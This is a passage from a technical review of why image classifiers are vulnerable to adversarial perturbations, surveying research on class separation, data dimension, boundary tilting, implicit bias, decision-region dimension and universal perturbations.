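| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05 of the full range of a pixel value.

Even the lowest of these exponents makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous. A class inside a box of volume exp(−nλ) must have a density of at least exp(nλ) somewhere. With n = 3,072 and λ = 0.80, the bound stays negative until ε reaches an l2 distance of about 28. Two noise images, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, are typically 22.6 apart. For 96 by 96 images, with λ = 2.91, the bound is vacuous up to a distance of about 160, and no two images can be more than 166 apart.

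The exponents are rough. A VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, which span at most 299 directions, so a box around them in 3,072 dimensions has no volume. To get a usable number, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made between 36 and 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. Most sides of the box therefore reflect the alterations more than the variety of the seeds. The researchers call the copies a numerical device and do not treat them as a fair sample of the class. They aimed for at least 30,000 images per class, barely more than the 27,648 dimensions of a 96-by-96 image. With so few images, the narrowest sides come out too short.

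A box can also be far larger than the region it encloses. The largest ball that fits inside a 3,072-dimensional cube has an exponent 3.3 higher than the cube's, and that difference is larger than any number in the table. Measuring the box instead of the region makes classes look less localised than they are, which is the opposite of the error caused by having too few images.

A high exponent is also weak evidence that the classes are far apart. The box around the whole VegSeed collection has an exponent of 2.31 at 96 by 96, not far below the 2.91 of the average class. Much of the localisation is therefore common to all the images, and sharing a small region does not make the classes more robust. The exponent probably rises with resolution because neighbouring pixels become more alike, so the differences between them hardly vary. For digits enlarged by copying pixels, the exponent would be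 infinite.

### More localised classes, more fragile networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also trained 192 networks. They used four designs at four resolutions on each collection, with ordinary training, adversarial training, or one of two defences that compress or denoise the image first. For every correctly classified test image, they searched for the smallest l2 change that made the network misclassify it.

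The next table shows the size of the change that fooled the most robust network on 90% of these images. The first number is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in grey levels out of 255. The number in brackets is the total l2 length of the change, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| | 64 by 64 | 128 by 128 | 256 by 256 | 400 by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 (2.9) | 2.6 (2.2) | 2.2 (3.8) | 1.7 (4.6) |
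| Food-30 | 4.5 (2.0) | 3.1 (2.7) | 2.4 (4.1) | 1.9 (5.2) |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 (0.9) | 1.6 (1.4) | 0.6 (1.1) | 0.5 (1.3) |

The change per pixel fell in every row, so a less visible change was enough to fool the network at higher resolution. The total length of the change mostly rose, but by much less than the factor of 6.25 that would have kept the change per pixel constant between 64 and 400 pixels a side. Adversarial training had removed the effect for enlarged digits, but it did not do so here. On Food-30, the most robust network at every size was adversarially trained, and the change needed to fool it still fell by more than half.

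A classifier can avoid this decline by averaging blocks of pixels, as it can for enlarged digits. If a classifier for 256 by 256 images shrank them this way and passed them to the network for 64 by 64 images, an attacker on VegSeed would need about 6.6 grey levels instead of 2.2, ignoring small differences in how the images are shrunk. The classifier would lose some clean accuracy, which was usually lower at low resolution. This suggests that the extra fragility comes more from the networks and their training than from the geometry of the images.

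The researchers also looked at attacks that must produce a particular wrong class. If that class's decision region fills a share V of the cube, concentration of measure implies that the attacker needs an extra l2 distance of at most about √(ln(1/V)/π). This is 0.86 for a tenth of the cube, regardless of the number of pixels. The theorem assumes that each class has limited density, which is unrealistic for these images, but the measured increase was also modest. On average over the target classes, the l2 change was 1.5 to 2 times as large as for an attack that could produce any wrong class.

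### How far apart are the classes?

If separation between classes is what makes robustness possible, we can check it more directly than volume. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest l-infinity distance between images of different classes in four data sets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

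| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual budget | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Two training images | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Test image and training image | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual budget, once a few duplicate or very noisy images are left out, such as three of SVHN's 73,257. If two differently labelled images are closer than twice the budget, the sets of inputs an attacker can reach from them overlap and, as *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) points out, no classifier can fit both robustly.

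When whole classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is robust to every change up to r. Yang and colleagues proved that the classifier's scores can also vary smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. If the CIFAR-10 classes were as far apart as their training images, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbations.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result for l2 changes. It recorded which training images of different classes an attacker could turn into the same picture, then calculated the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on those images. For CIFAR-10, this error was zero at an l2 budget of 2, where the best model with a certified defence had an error of 80%. That comparison favours the ideal classifier, which only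 has to handle the images it was built around. A fairer test used 3,000 training images of planes, birds and ships. At a budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero, a form of adversarial training could not get much below 60% on the same images, compared with 67% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

However, distances between samples can greatly exaggerate the distance between classes. In the l-infinity norm, two CIFAR-10 images pass the test if just one of their 3,072 values differs by more than 16 grey levels. Random samples in many dimensions are also far apart even when the classes are close. The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are 0.3 apart, but in 500 dimensions, samples of 10,000 points from each would almost certainly contain no pair closer than 1. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not prove that the underlying distributions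 are separated, but argue that close pairs must at least be too rare to turn up in the test sets.

Human judgements give a stricter test. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to change what an MNIST digit really shows. For each digit, they found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original towards it within a fixed l-infinity limit. People then labelled the result. With a limit of 0.3, the label changed for 21% of the digits, or 26% when the researchers made the alterations by hand. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The true classes are evidently closer together than the training digits, whose separation of 0.737 would suggest that changes of up to 0.368 are safe. The experiment does not show a problem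 at the usual limit of 0.1.

There is some evidence that a few per cent of CIFAR-10 images lie within the usual budget of a real class boundary, which the distances between samples do not reveal. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked a network with a robust accuracy of 73.7% at 8/255 and collected the 2,629 altered images that fooled it. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify them. By the researchers' criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked images correctly. This estimate is uncertain because the three people were members of the research team and the images are tiny. For most images, though, the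 classes seem far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn

A finite network with one hidden layer can separate bounded classes with a positive margin if the classes are a positive distance apart, according to *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026). However, the existence of such a network doesn't guarantee that training on examples will find a robust one.

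Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a task that separates the two problems. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary rule maps them to one of two labels. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign reveals the label. A classifier that reads only the last coordinate is perfectly accurate and easy to learn, but a tiny change to the input can flip its prediction. A robust classifier also exists. It rounds the other coordinates to +1 or −1 and applies the rule, so it withstands any change smaller than 1.

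To learn that robust classifier, an algorithm has to discover the rule, and it can learn nothing from the examples about combinations they do not contain. With a million training examples, 27 dimensions are enough to keep any learning algorithm below 51% robust accuracy, averaged over the possible rules. Yet the classes are as localised as possible, since they are finite sets of points with no volume and an intrinsic dimension of 0. They are also well separated, with points of different classes always at least 2 apart. Their effective dimension is high, however, because 26 coordinates vary independently.

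Prach and Lampert also proved an upper limit on the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier. If inputs lie in the d-dimensional unit cube and some classifier withstands l-infinity changes of 0.1, then a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example needs at most 37 × 10^d examples to reach an average robust accuracy of 99% against changes of 0.05. The factor 10^d is the number of small boxes needed to cover the cube. A low-dimensional surface passes through far fewer boxes, so data on it would require far fewer examples. Low dimension can therefore make a robust classifier much easier to learn, although a robust classifier can exist without it.

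## Why are networks fragile when the data are low-dimensional?

Low-dimensional data can leave wide gaps between classes, so a robust classifier can exist. Ordinary training still tends to produce a fragile one because it evaluates the network only on the data, which leaves the network's behaviour just off the data almost unconstrained.

### A boundary fixed only where it crosses the data

Suppose every input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, but all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0. One class sits at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1. A linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and picks the class by the sign of the result. Because x₂ is always 0 in the data, w₂ has no effect on the classifier's output there, and training leaves it at its random starting value. The decision boundary has to cross the line x₂ = 0 somewhere between the two classes, but it can cross at any angle.

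If w₂ is 0, the boundary is perpendicular to the line and an attacker has to move a point by 1 to cross it. If w₂ is ten times w₁, the classifier is still perfectly accurate on the data, but the boundary makes an angle of less than 6 degrees with the line, and a change of 0.1 is enough, nearly all of it in x₂.

Many small weights on unused coordinates bring the boundary as close as one large weight does. With g unused coordinates, each with a tenth of the weight of w₁, the distance to the boundary is 1/√(1 + g/100) in the l2 norm and 1/(1 + g/10) in the l-infinity norm. These distances are 0.71 and 0.09 for g = 100, and 0.18 and 0.003 for g = 3,000.

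### Tilted and dimpled boundaries

Tanay and Griffin call this mechanism boundary tilting. They compared a linear classifier's boundary with the one halfway between the two class averages, and showed that the angle between these boundaries determines how fragile the classifier is. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary can make the classifier arbitrarily fragile with almost no loss of accuracy. In their experiments, a stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) removed the most extreme adversarial examples.

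Unlike a flat boundary, which has only one tilt, a deep network's boundary can bend. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) describes how a bending boundary could end up close to the data everywhere. Early in training, the boundary quickly moves until it lies almost along the surface that contains the images. It then slowly forms shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on the correct side. A short step straight off the surface can then cross the boundary. This step should look like noise, because it does not lead towards images of another class.

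Both accounts attribute fragility to directions in which the data barely vary, so removing those directions should help. But compressing images to their main directions of variation has not made networks as robust as this suggests. The noise-like perturbations may also have another explanation. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on features that are easily disturbed but help to predict the class. If attacks exploit such features, the decision boundary is close to the images partly because the network has learned real patterns in them.

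### Starting weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of the line example for neural networks. They consider data that lie exactly on a flat surface through the origin and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient for each neuron's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it has no component perpendicular to the surface. Training therefore leaves the perpendicular part of the weights at its random starting value.

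With standard starting weights, the components that training leaves unchanged make the network's output change quickly as an input moves off the data surface. Melamed and colleagues proved that moving an input along a single direction, the same for every input, reverses the network's answer. The required change is proportional to the size of the network's output, which stays modest because training nearly stops once the examples are safely classified. A typical input's length grows like √d, where d is the ambient dimension, so the change becomes smaller relative to the input as d grows. The proof requires many more unused dimensions than neurons, about 67,000 for a network of 100 neurons, but the experiments showed the same effect in much smaller settings and in deeper networks.

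Given this cause, two remedies are to start training from smaller weights or to add a penalty that shrinks every weight a little at each step, including those that the data would otherwise leave unchanged. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The distance to the decision boundary grew for off-manifold and unrestricted attacks but hardly changed for attacks within the 32 dimensions.

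### Weights that act as biases

Haldar, Xing and Song give a different explanation, which doesn't depend on the starting weights. In their model, the data form k clusters. Each input starts as a signal in d dimensions, which a distance-preserving map places in a larger space of D dimensions. The model then adds a separate random shift to each cluster, with variance τ² in each of the D coordinates, and a little noise to each input. The dimension gap is g = D − d.

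Each neuron's weights can be split into two parts. One lies along the d signal directions and responds to the signal. The other lies along the remaining g directions, where all inputs from a cluster have the same shift apart from noise. This second part therefore adds nearly the same amount to the neuron's total for every input in the cluster, much like a bias (an added constant). This is harmless unless an attacker changes an input's coordinates in those g directions.

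A border around an image shows how this differs from leftover starting weights. If the border is always black (value 0), the weights on its pixels get no gradient and stay at their starting values. If the border is always grey (value 0.5), training adjusts those weights because they help to set the constant. The attacker can change the border in either case.

The two accounts also differ on what happens if training continues indefinitely. In the line example, training with the usual loss keeps increasing w₁ while w₂ stays fixed, so the tilt eventually disappears. This happens extremely slowly because w₁ grows like the logarithm of training time, and reaching 10 takes about 150 times as much training as reaching 5. Haldar and colleagues conclude that leftover weights matter in practice but cannot be the basic cause. In their model, the off-manifold weights come from the data, so they grow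 with the others and the fragility remains at convergence.

### The dimension-gap theorem

For a fully trained network with one layer of ReLU neurons, Haldar and colleagues proved that an off-manifold attack succeeds with an l-infinity size of at most a constant times

d√(2 log 2g) ÷ (cgτ),

where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. Their assumptions force τ to shrink like 1/√D, so for fixed d the bound falls roughly like √(log g / g) and approaches zero. Raising the gap from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts it by a factor of about eight.

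The l2 bound falls at first and then levels off above zero, at a size no smaller than that of the corresponding on-manifold attack. Much of the l-infinity result therefore comes from the choice of norm.

The theorem also requires gτ² to exceed about 2,900, even with two clusters, and Dτ² to stay small compared with d. So, strictly, it covers only signals with thousands of dimensions, far more than most estimates give for image data.

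The simulations fall outside those conditions but still follow the predicted trends. Haldar and colleagues trained networks of 2,000 neurons on 1,000 points with d = 100, then found the attack size that cut accuracy to 10%. As D grew, smaller off-manifold attacks could do this, and unrestricted attacks relied less on the signal directions. With D fixed at 2,000, networks became more robust as d rose. Starting from weights a hundred times smaller, or penalising large weights, improved robustness only slightly.

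They also added grey borders to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156 without changing the distance between any two images. With wider borders, the l2 change needed to fool the networks, averaged over 30 training runs, fell and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. A network that ignored the border would have been as robust as before, so the added fragility again comes from training.

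A third experiment used photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, and vulnerability to l-infinity attacks rose with resolution. This is weaker support for the theorem, because going from 64 to 320 pixels makes the l2 distances between images about five times as large, whereas the theorem assumes they stay the same. The way networks are built and initialised could explain the result equally well.

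### Useful directions that training learns slowly

Some directions in which the data vary little are still useful for telling classes apart. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, give the example of birds and insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but a few insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak varies much less, but it tells the two apart in those cases. The paper calls high-variance directions on-manifold and low-variance ones off-manifold, a looser use of the terms than elsewhere.

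Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the high-variance direction, so it learns the low-variance direction slowly. For linear models, they proved that the time needed to learn it grows with the square of the ratio between the two standard deviations. If wing length varies a hundred times as much as the beak feature, learning to use the beak properly takes about 10,000 times as long. Long before then, the network is accurate on nearly every example, but its boundary still runs close to many of them. This could explain why removing unused dimensions does not make networks robust, since the useful low-variance directions that remain are still hard to learn.

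If the explanation is right, much longer training should make networks more robust. Haldar and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on MNIST and 4,000 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy on MNIST stopped improving early, but robust accuracy kept rising. With an optimiser that takes larger steps in flat directions, robust accuracy reached about 80% at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, compared with 3.5% in an earlier study. On CIFAR-10 it reached about 60% at 8/255, above the 47% they cite for an adversarially trained network.

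These scores are probably too high. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, and after thousands of epochs the loss is so close to zero that the gradient may be too small to follow. The gains also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the activations during training.

### Attacks that follow the data

Some attacks stay on the data manifold. Haldar and colleagues credit Stutz, Hein and Schiele with distinguishing on-manifold from off-manifold adversarial examples. In 2019, Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks on image classifiers leave the manifold, but that attacks confined to it also succeed. They regard an on-manifold adversarial example as an ordinary error on an unseen image. The adversarial examples that Gilmer and colleagues found in their concentric spheres experiment fit this description, since the attack never left the inner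 sphere.

Fixing the tilt of the boundary therefore cannot be enough to make a network robust. The MNIST experiment also suggests this, because smaller starting weights barely affected attacks within the 32 dimensions.

### Why training prefers a fragile solution

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data, and a training method's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is called its implicit bias. For the networks considered here, ordinary training with the usual losses moves towards solutions that classify every example by a set margin while keeping the sum of squared weights small. This also puts the boundary as far as possible from the data in a linear classifier, but not necessarily in a ReLU network.

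In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied nearly orthogonal training inputs of length √d. They first built a robust network by hand, with one neuron for each example and a negative bias that keeps the neuron inactive on all the others. Fooling this network takes an l2 change proportional to √d, which is the best possible.

They then proved that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does not reach such a network. With m examples divided between the classes in fixed proportions, a change of size proportional to √(d/m) is enough to fool the trained network on all of them. The same change works for every example, apart from its sign, and adding neurons does not help. The main limitation is that the result covers only small training sets. Even if the examples are exactly at right angles to each other,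 m can be at most about d/3, or 1,024 for CIFAR-sized inputs.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) largely removed that limit by replacing single examples with k clusters that can each contain many examples. The trained network classifies new inputs correctly, but a change proportional to √(d/k) fools it. When the clusters are tight, fooling a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would take a change proportional to √d. With 100 clusters, a change about ten times smaller therefore fools the network.

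The penalty on weights explains the preference. Suppose one class has 50 clusters, with centres of length 1 at right angles to one another. A single neuron that points towards all 50 centres can give each an output of 1 with a sum of squared weights of about 14, while fifty separate neurons need at least 100. The shared neuron therefore has a smaller penalty, but an attacker can lower its output by moving the input slightly against every centre at once, because the small changes add up. If separate neurons respond only to their own clusters, only one of those changes has an effect.

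This attack is a combination of the cluster centres, so it stays within the directions that the data occupy, although the resulting input is not a typical member of any cluster. Low-dimensional data can therefore make networks fragile even when there are no unused directions.

### Changing the activation, the labels or the loss

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) changes the neuron instead of the data. It raises the ReLU output to a power p and rescales it, so a neuron responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction. Suppose there are 100 clusters with centres of length 1, split equally between two classes. An l2 attack of size 0.1 can shift an input by 0.01 along every centre. In the averaging network, these shifts add up to 1, which is enough to cancel the correct output. With one neuron per cluster and p = 3, the correct neuron's output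 falls only to 0.97, and the 50 opposing neurons together contribute 0.00005. This network withstands attacks up to about 0.7, regardless of the number of clusters.

Min and Vidal proved this robustness for networks they wrote down explicitly. It is partly a conjecture that training finds these networks, though experiments with shallow networks support it. If the power is too high, nearly all outputs and gradients vanish and training stalls.

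Li and colleagues proved the other half of the conjecture, that ordinary ReLU neurons learn averages of the cluster centres, for the case where the centres are exactly perpendicular and the starting weights are small. They also showed that a network of ordinary neurons learns the clusters separately if the training labels identify the cluster and not just the class. The two-class classifier built from this network is as robust as possible, up to a constant factor. More detailed labels also improved robustness in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This remedy is practical only where someone can supply such labels.

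Adversarial training changes the loss by perturbing the training points. In the line example, this gives x₂ values other than 0, so a large w₂ now causes errors and training reduces it. Haldar and colleagues describe this as closing the dimension gap, since the perturbed examples fill a small ball around every data point and therefore have the full ambient dimension. For data from a mixture of normal distributions, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives conditions under which gradient flow on an adversarial loss approaches the best possible robust classifier, though only for a simplified linear model. With adversarial training, the network has to learn from data that vary in thousands of directions instead of a few dozen, and Haldar and colleagues suggest that this is why it needs so many more examples.

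## Do robust networks have lower-dimensional decision regions?

Salvatore and colleagues report that, among the networks they measured, those that best resist attacks have the lowest-dimensional decision regions. One might expect adversarial training to produce larger, higher-dimensional regions, because it pushes a network to keep its answer even under the worst perturbation of each training image within the budget. They conclude that no network can become robust without a reduction in dimension. They mainly measure an effective dimension, the participation ratio of points sampled from the region.

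### Sampling what a network is sure of

Salvatore and colleagues call the region where a network is more than 90% confident of a class the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They draw each sample by starting from noise, with every value chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. They then change the image step by step to raise the network's confidence in the class, resetting any value that leaves the range, and stop once confidence passes 90%. They compute the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour dimension from up to a million samples. The second method underestimates high dimensions, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

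| | Ambient dimension | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
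| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The model CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so its region for a text is the set of images that score above a threshold, which Salvatore and colleagues set at 0.6. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 on a simple description, and noise about 0.25, so the region leaves out ordinary photographs of the thing described. The region's dimension was as high for the nonsense text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" as for "a photo of a bedroom".

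Salvatore and colleagues call the gap in dimension between a network's decision regions and photographs exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. A standard network confidently classifies an enormous number of images as cats, and nearly all of them look like static to a person.

### From dimension to distance

Their explanation of adversarial examples is that a region extending in nearly every direction comes close to every image, including images of other classes. They illustrate it with a simple model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is roughly

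(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid is flat. A random point and a random centre differ by 1/6 per coordinate, on average, in squared distance, and a flat ellipsoid cannot reduce that. In the other d directions the ellipsoid extends towards the point, and the second term is whatever distance its radius does not cover.

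For CIFAR-sized images and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance is about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions, close to the 512 between two random images. It falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues chose these radii so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid has about the volume they estimate for a standard network's region.

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the usual attack budget, a change of 8/255 to every value, gives an l2 distance of only 1.7. Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is therefore typically four times too far away for such an attack to reach. The distance in the model also depends on the ellipsoid's size as much as on its dimension. If all 3,072 radii shrink to 1, the squared distance rises to about 468, although the participation ratio is still 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that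 dimension alone does not determine distance.

### Eighteen networks

The stronger evidence is a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Their robust accuracy at 8/255 ranges from 0% to over 70%. Both the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate fall as robust accuracy rises. The same trend appears in ImageNet networks, where Salvatore and colleagues measured nine classes with an 80% threshold.

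They also recorded how far each noise image moved to reach the region. The squared distance was close to zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for those with the lowest. A squared distance of 600 is larger than that between two random images. Both figures are upper limits because gradient ascent may not find the nearest point in the region.

Decision regions within the same network differ considerably in dimension. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. Some samples from these three regions look like the right animal, even though the search began with noise and the network was never trained to generate pictures. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and every sample looked like noise. Some of that network's regions are nearly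 as spread out as a standard network's, so much of the fall in dimension seems to come after a network has already become fairly robust.

### How much of the dimension is leftover noise?

Each sample is a noise image plus the change the search made. If that change is tiny, the samples have almost the same dimension as pure noise. A million images of pure noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. At ImageNet size, the same calculation gives about 130,800. The figures for the two standard networks, about 3,060 and over 130,000, are what one would get without running the search.

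Two results in the appendices also suggest that the standard networks' samples resemble noise. The samples' variances cluster tightly around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12 (about 0.083) in every direction. The samples also have as much fine detail as coarse, like white noise, whereas coarse patterns dominate in photographs.

The measured dimension therefore depends heavily on the starting point. If the search began from photographs of other classes, a standard network would again require only tiny changes to the images, so the samples would keep roughly the dimension of photographs. The participation ratio would probably be nearer 10 than 3,060, even though the network and the region would be the same. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs for the truck class, but compared only the distances, which were slightly shorter than those from noise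 and closely correlated with them across networks. That justifies using noise to compare how far away the regions are, but it doesn't show that the dimension is independent of the starting point.

The correlation between robustness and dimension is therefore partly a result of how the samples are generated. In a fragile network, a small change is enough to produce a confident wrong answer, so the samples stay close to their starting noise and their measured dimension is high. In a robust network, the samples have to move much further, so the search can reshape them. But the dimension would have stayed high if they had moved in thousands of different directions, so its fall to about 250 is a real finding about what robust networks respond to.

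The fixed threshold of 90% may exaggerate the contrast. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident in CIFAR-10 test images, but robust networks are only 60% to 70% confident in the ones they classify correctly. The search therefore has to push a robust network well past its usual confidence, into a region that excludes typical photographs. It failed to reach the threshold for two pairs of network and class, both involving highly robust networks. Adjusting the threshold to each network's confidence on real images would make the comparison fairer.

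It is also unclear whether the regions of robust networks are becoming more like the set of natural images. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the samples with those in photographs. The overlap was about chance level for standard networks and only slightly higher for robust ones. The regions of robust networks have fewer dimensions, but these are mostly not the dimensions in which photographs vary.

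None of the 18 networks was trained to have low-dimensional regions. Adversarial training also lowers a network's confidence and makes its output change more slowly, and either effect could make the samples travel farther. To show that dimension is the cause, someone would have to reduce it directly, without adversarial training, and measure robustness. Salvatore and colleagues suggest such training methods but do not test one.

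### An earlier measurement with the opposite trend

The most direct contrary evidence comes from an earlier paper that shares two of the three authors, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022). It studied the same kind of region, but measured how easily a random slice through the input space hits the region rather than how samples spread.

Two flat surfaces in random positions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space around them, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. Fort and colleagues used this fact to estimate the dimension of the region of images that a network assigns to a target class with at least 50% confidence. They took a random flat slice through a training image of another class and searched the slice for an image in that region. If slices need at least k dimensions for the search to succeed,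 the region has an effective dimension of about D − k, where D is the dimension of the input space (3,072 for CIFAR-10). For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, so every class had an effective dimension above 3,000.

By this measure, better networks mostly had higher-dimensional regions. The dimension rose with network width and the amount of training data, and fell when the training labels were random. It was also higher in networks that better withstood random noise and 15 common kinds of image corruption. The exception was combining several networks into an ensemble, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

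The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, because resisting random corruption is much easier than resisting a chosen attack, and the networks in this comparison had no adversarial training. Neither paper applies both measures to the same networks, and the 2026 paper does not discuss the difference. Still, it shows that robust networks do not always have lower-dimensional decision regions. The pattern may hold only for adversarial robustness and for one way of drawing samples.

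The papers also disagree about photographs. For a CIFAR-10 class, Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of 260, and Salvatore and colleagues about 10. The lower figure is more credible, because Fort and colleagues also report that 98 principal components carry 90% of the variance. The participation ratio, as usually defined, then cannot exceed 98/0.81, or 121, so they must have used a different formula or made a mistake. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match natural images.

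### A full-dimensional region with one weak direction

A decision region can extend in every direction even if its boundary is sensitive to changes in only one. Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-sized images, which have 3,072 values between 0 and 1, uses a single value and assigns class A if it is above 0.5 and class B otherwise. The region for A is half of the cube of possible images. It spans the cube's full width in 3,071 directions and half the width in the other, so points spread evenly through it have a participation ratio of 3,071.4. Changing any of the other 3,071 values does not affect the classification.

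Whether this classifier is robust depends on the data. If the value is always 1 in images of A and 0 in images of B, the classifier withstands every l-infinity change smaller than 0.5. If it is 0.51 in A and 0.49 in B, a change of 0.02 is enough to fool it every time. The regions are identical in the two cases, so we cannot tell from their dimension whether a classifier is robust. The example also rules out the strict claim that robustness requires low-dimensional decision regions, although the claim could still hold for the networks that people train in practice.

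The decision boundary of a real network is curved, but close to a given image it is often nearly flat. The shortest way across is then perpendicular to the boundary. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the smallest successful perturbation for a network that is approximately linear around an image. Each class score has a gradient, which points in the direction that raises the score fastest. The perturbation points along the difference between the gradients of the correct class and the class with the nearest boundary. With ten classes, it therefore lies in a space of at most ten dimensions, however many pixels the image has.

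Other directions help an attacker only to the extent that they line up with the normal. According to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space typically captures a share √(k/d) of the gradient's length. For an ImageNet photograph, 100 random dimensions capture about 2.6%, so an attacker confined to them needs a perturbation nearly 40 times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. In the experiments in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), the success of l2 attacks likewise depended on the perturbation budget multiplied by √(k/d), so an attacker with a quarter of the dimensions needs twice the budget.

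Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, tested the idea by removing certain directions from adversarial perturbations. They used a network's weights and the pattern of neurons active for an input to calculate a small subspace in which they expected the network to be sensitive. On MNIST, deleting the part of each perturbation that lay in this subspace lowered the attack success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%. Deleting the part that lay in a random subspace of the same dimension lowered it only to 25.42%.

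### One perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single perturbation can fool a network on most images. An attacker therefore doesn't have to compute a new perturbation each time, as they would if every image had its own unrelated sensitive direction. Their algorithm goes through a set of photographs one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails on a photograph, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that takes the photograph across the decision boundary, then scales or clips the total back to the allowed size.

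A single perturbation that shifted each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255 changed the answers of ImageNet networks on 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, too few to cover all 1,000 classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on over 30% of the new photographs. The networks assigned most of the altered photographs to a few dominant classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large parts of the image space.

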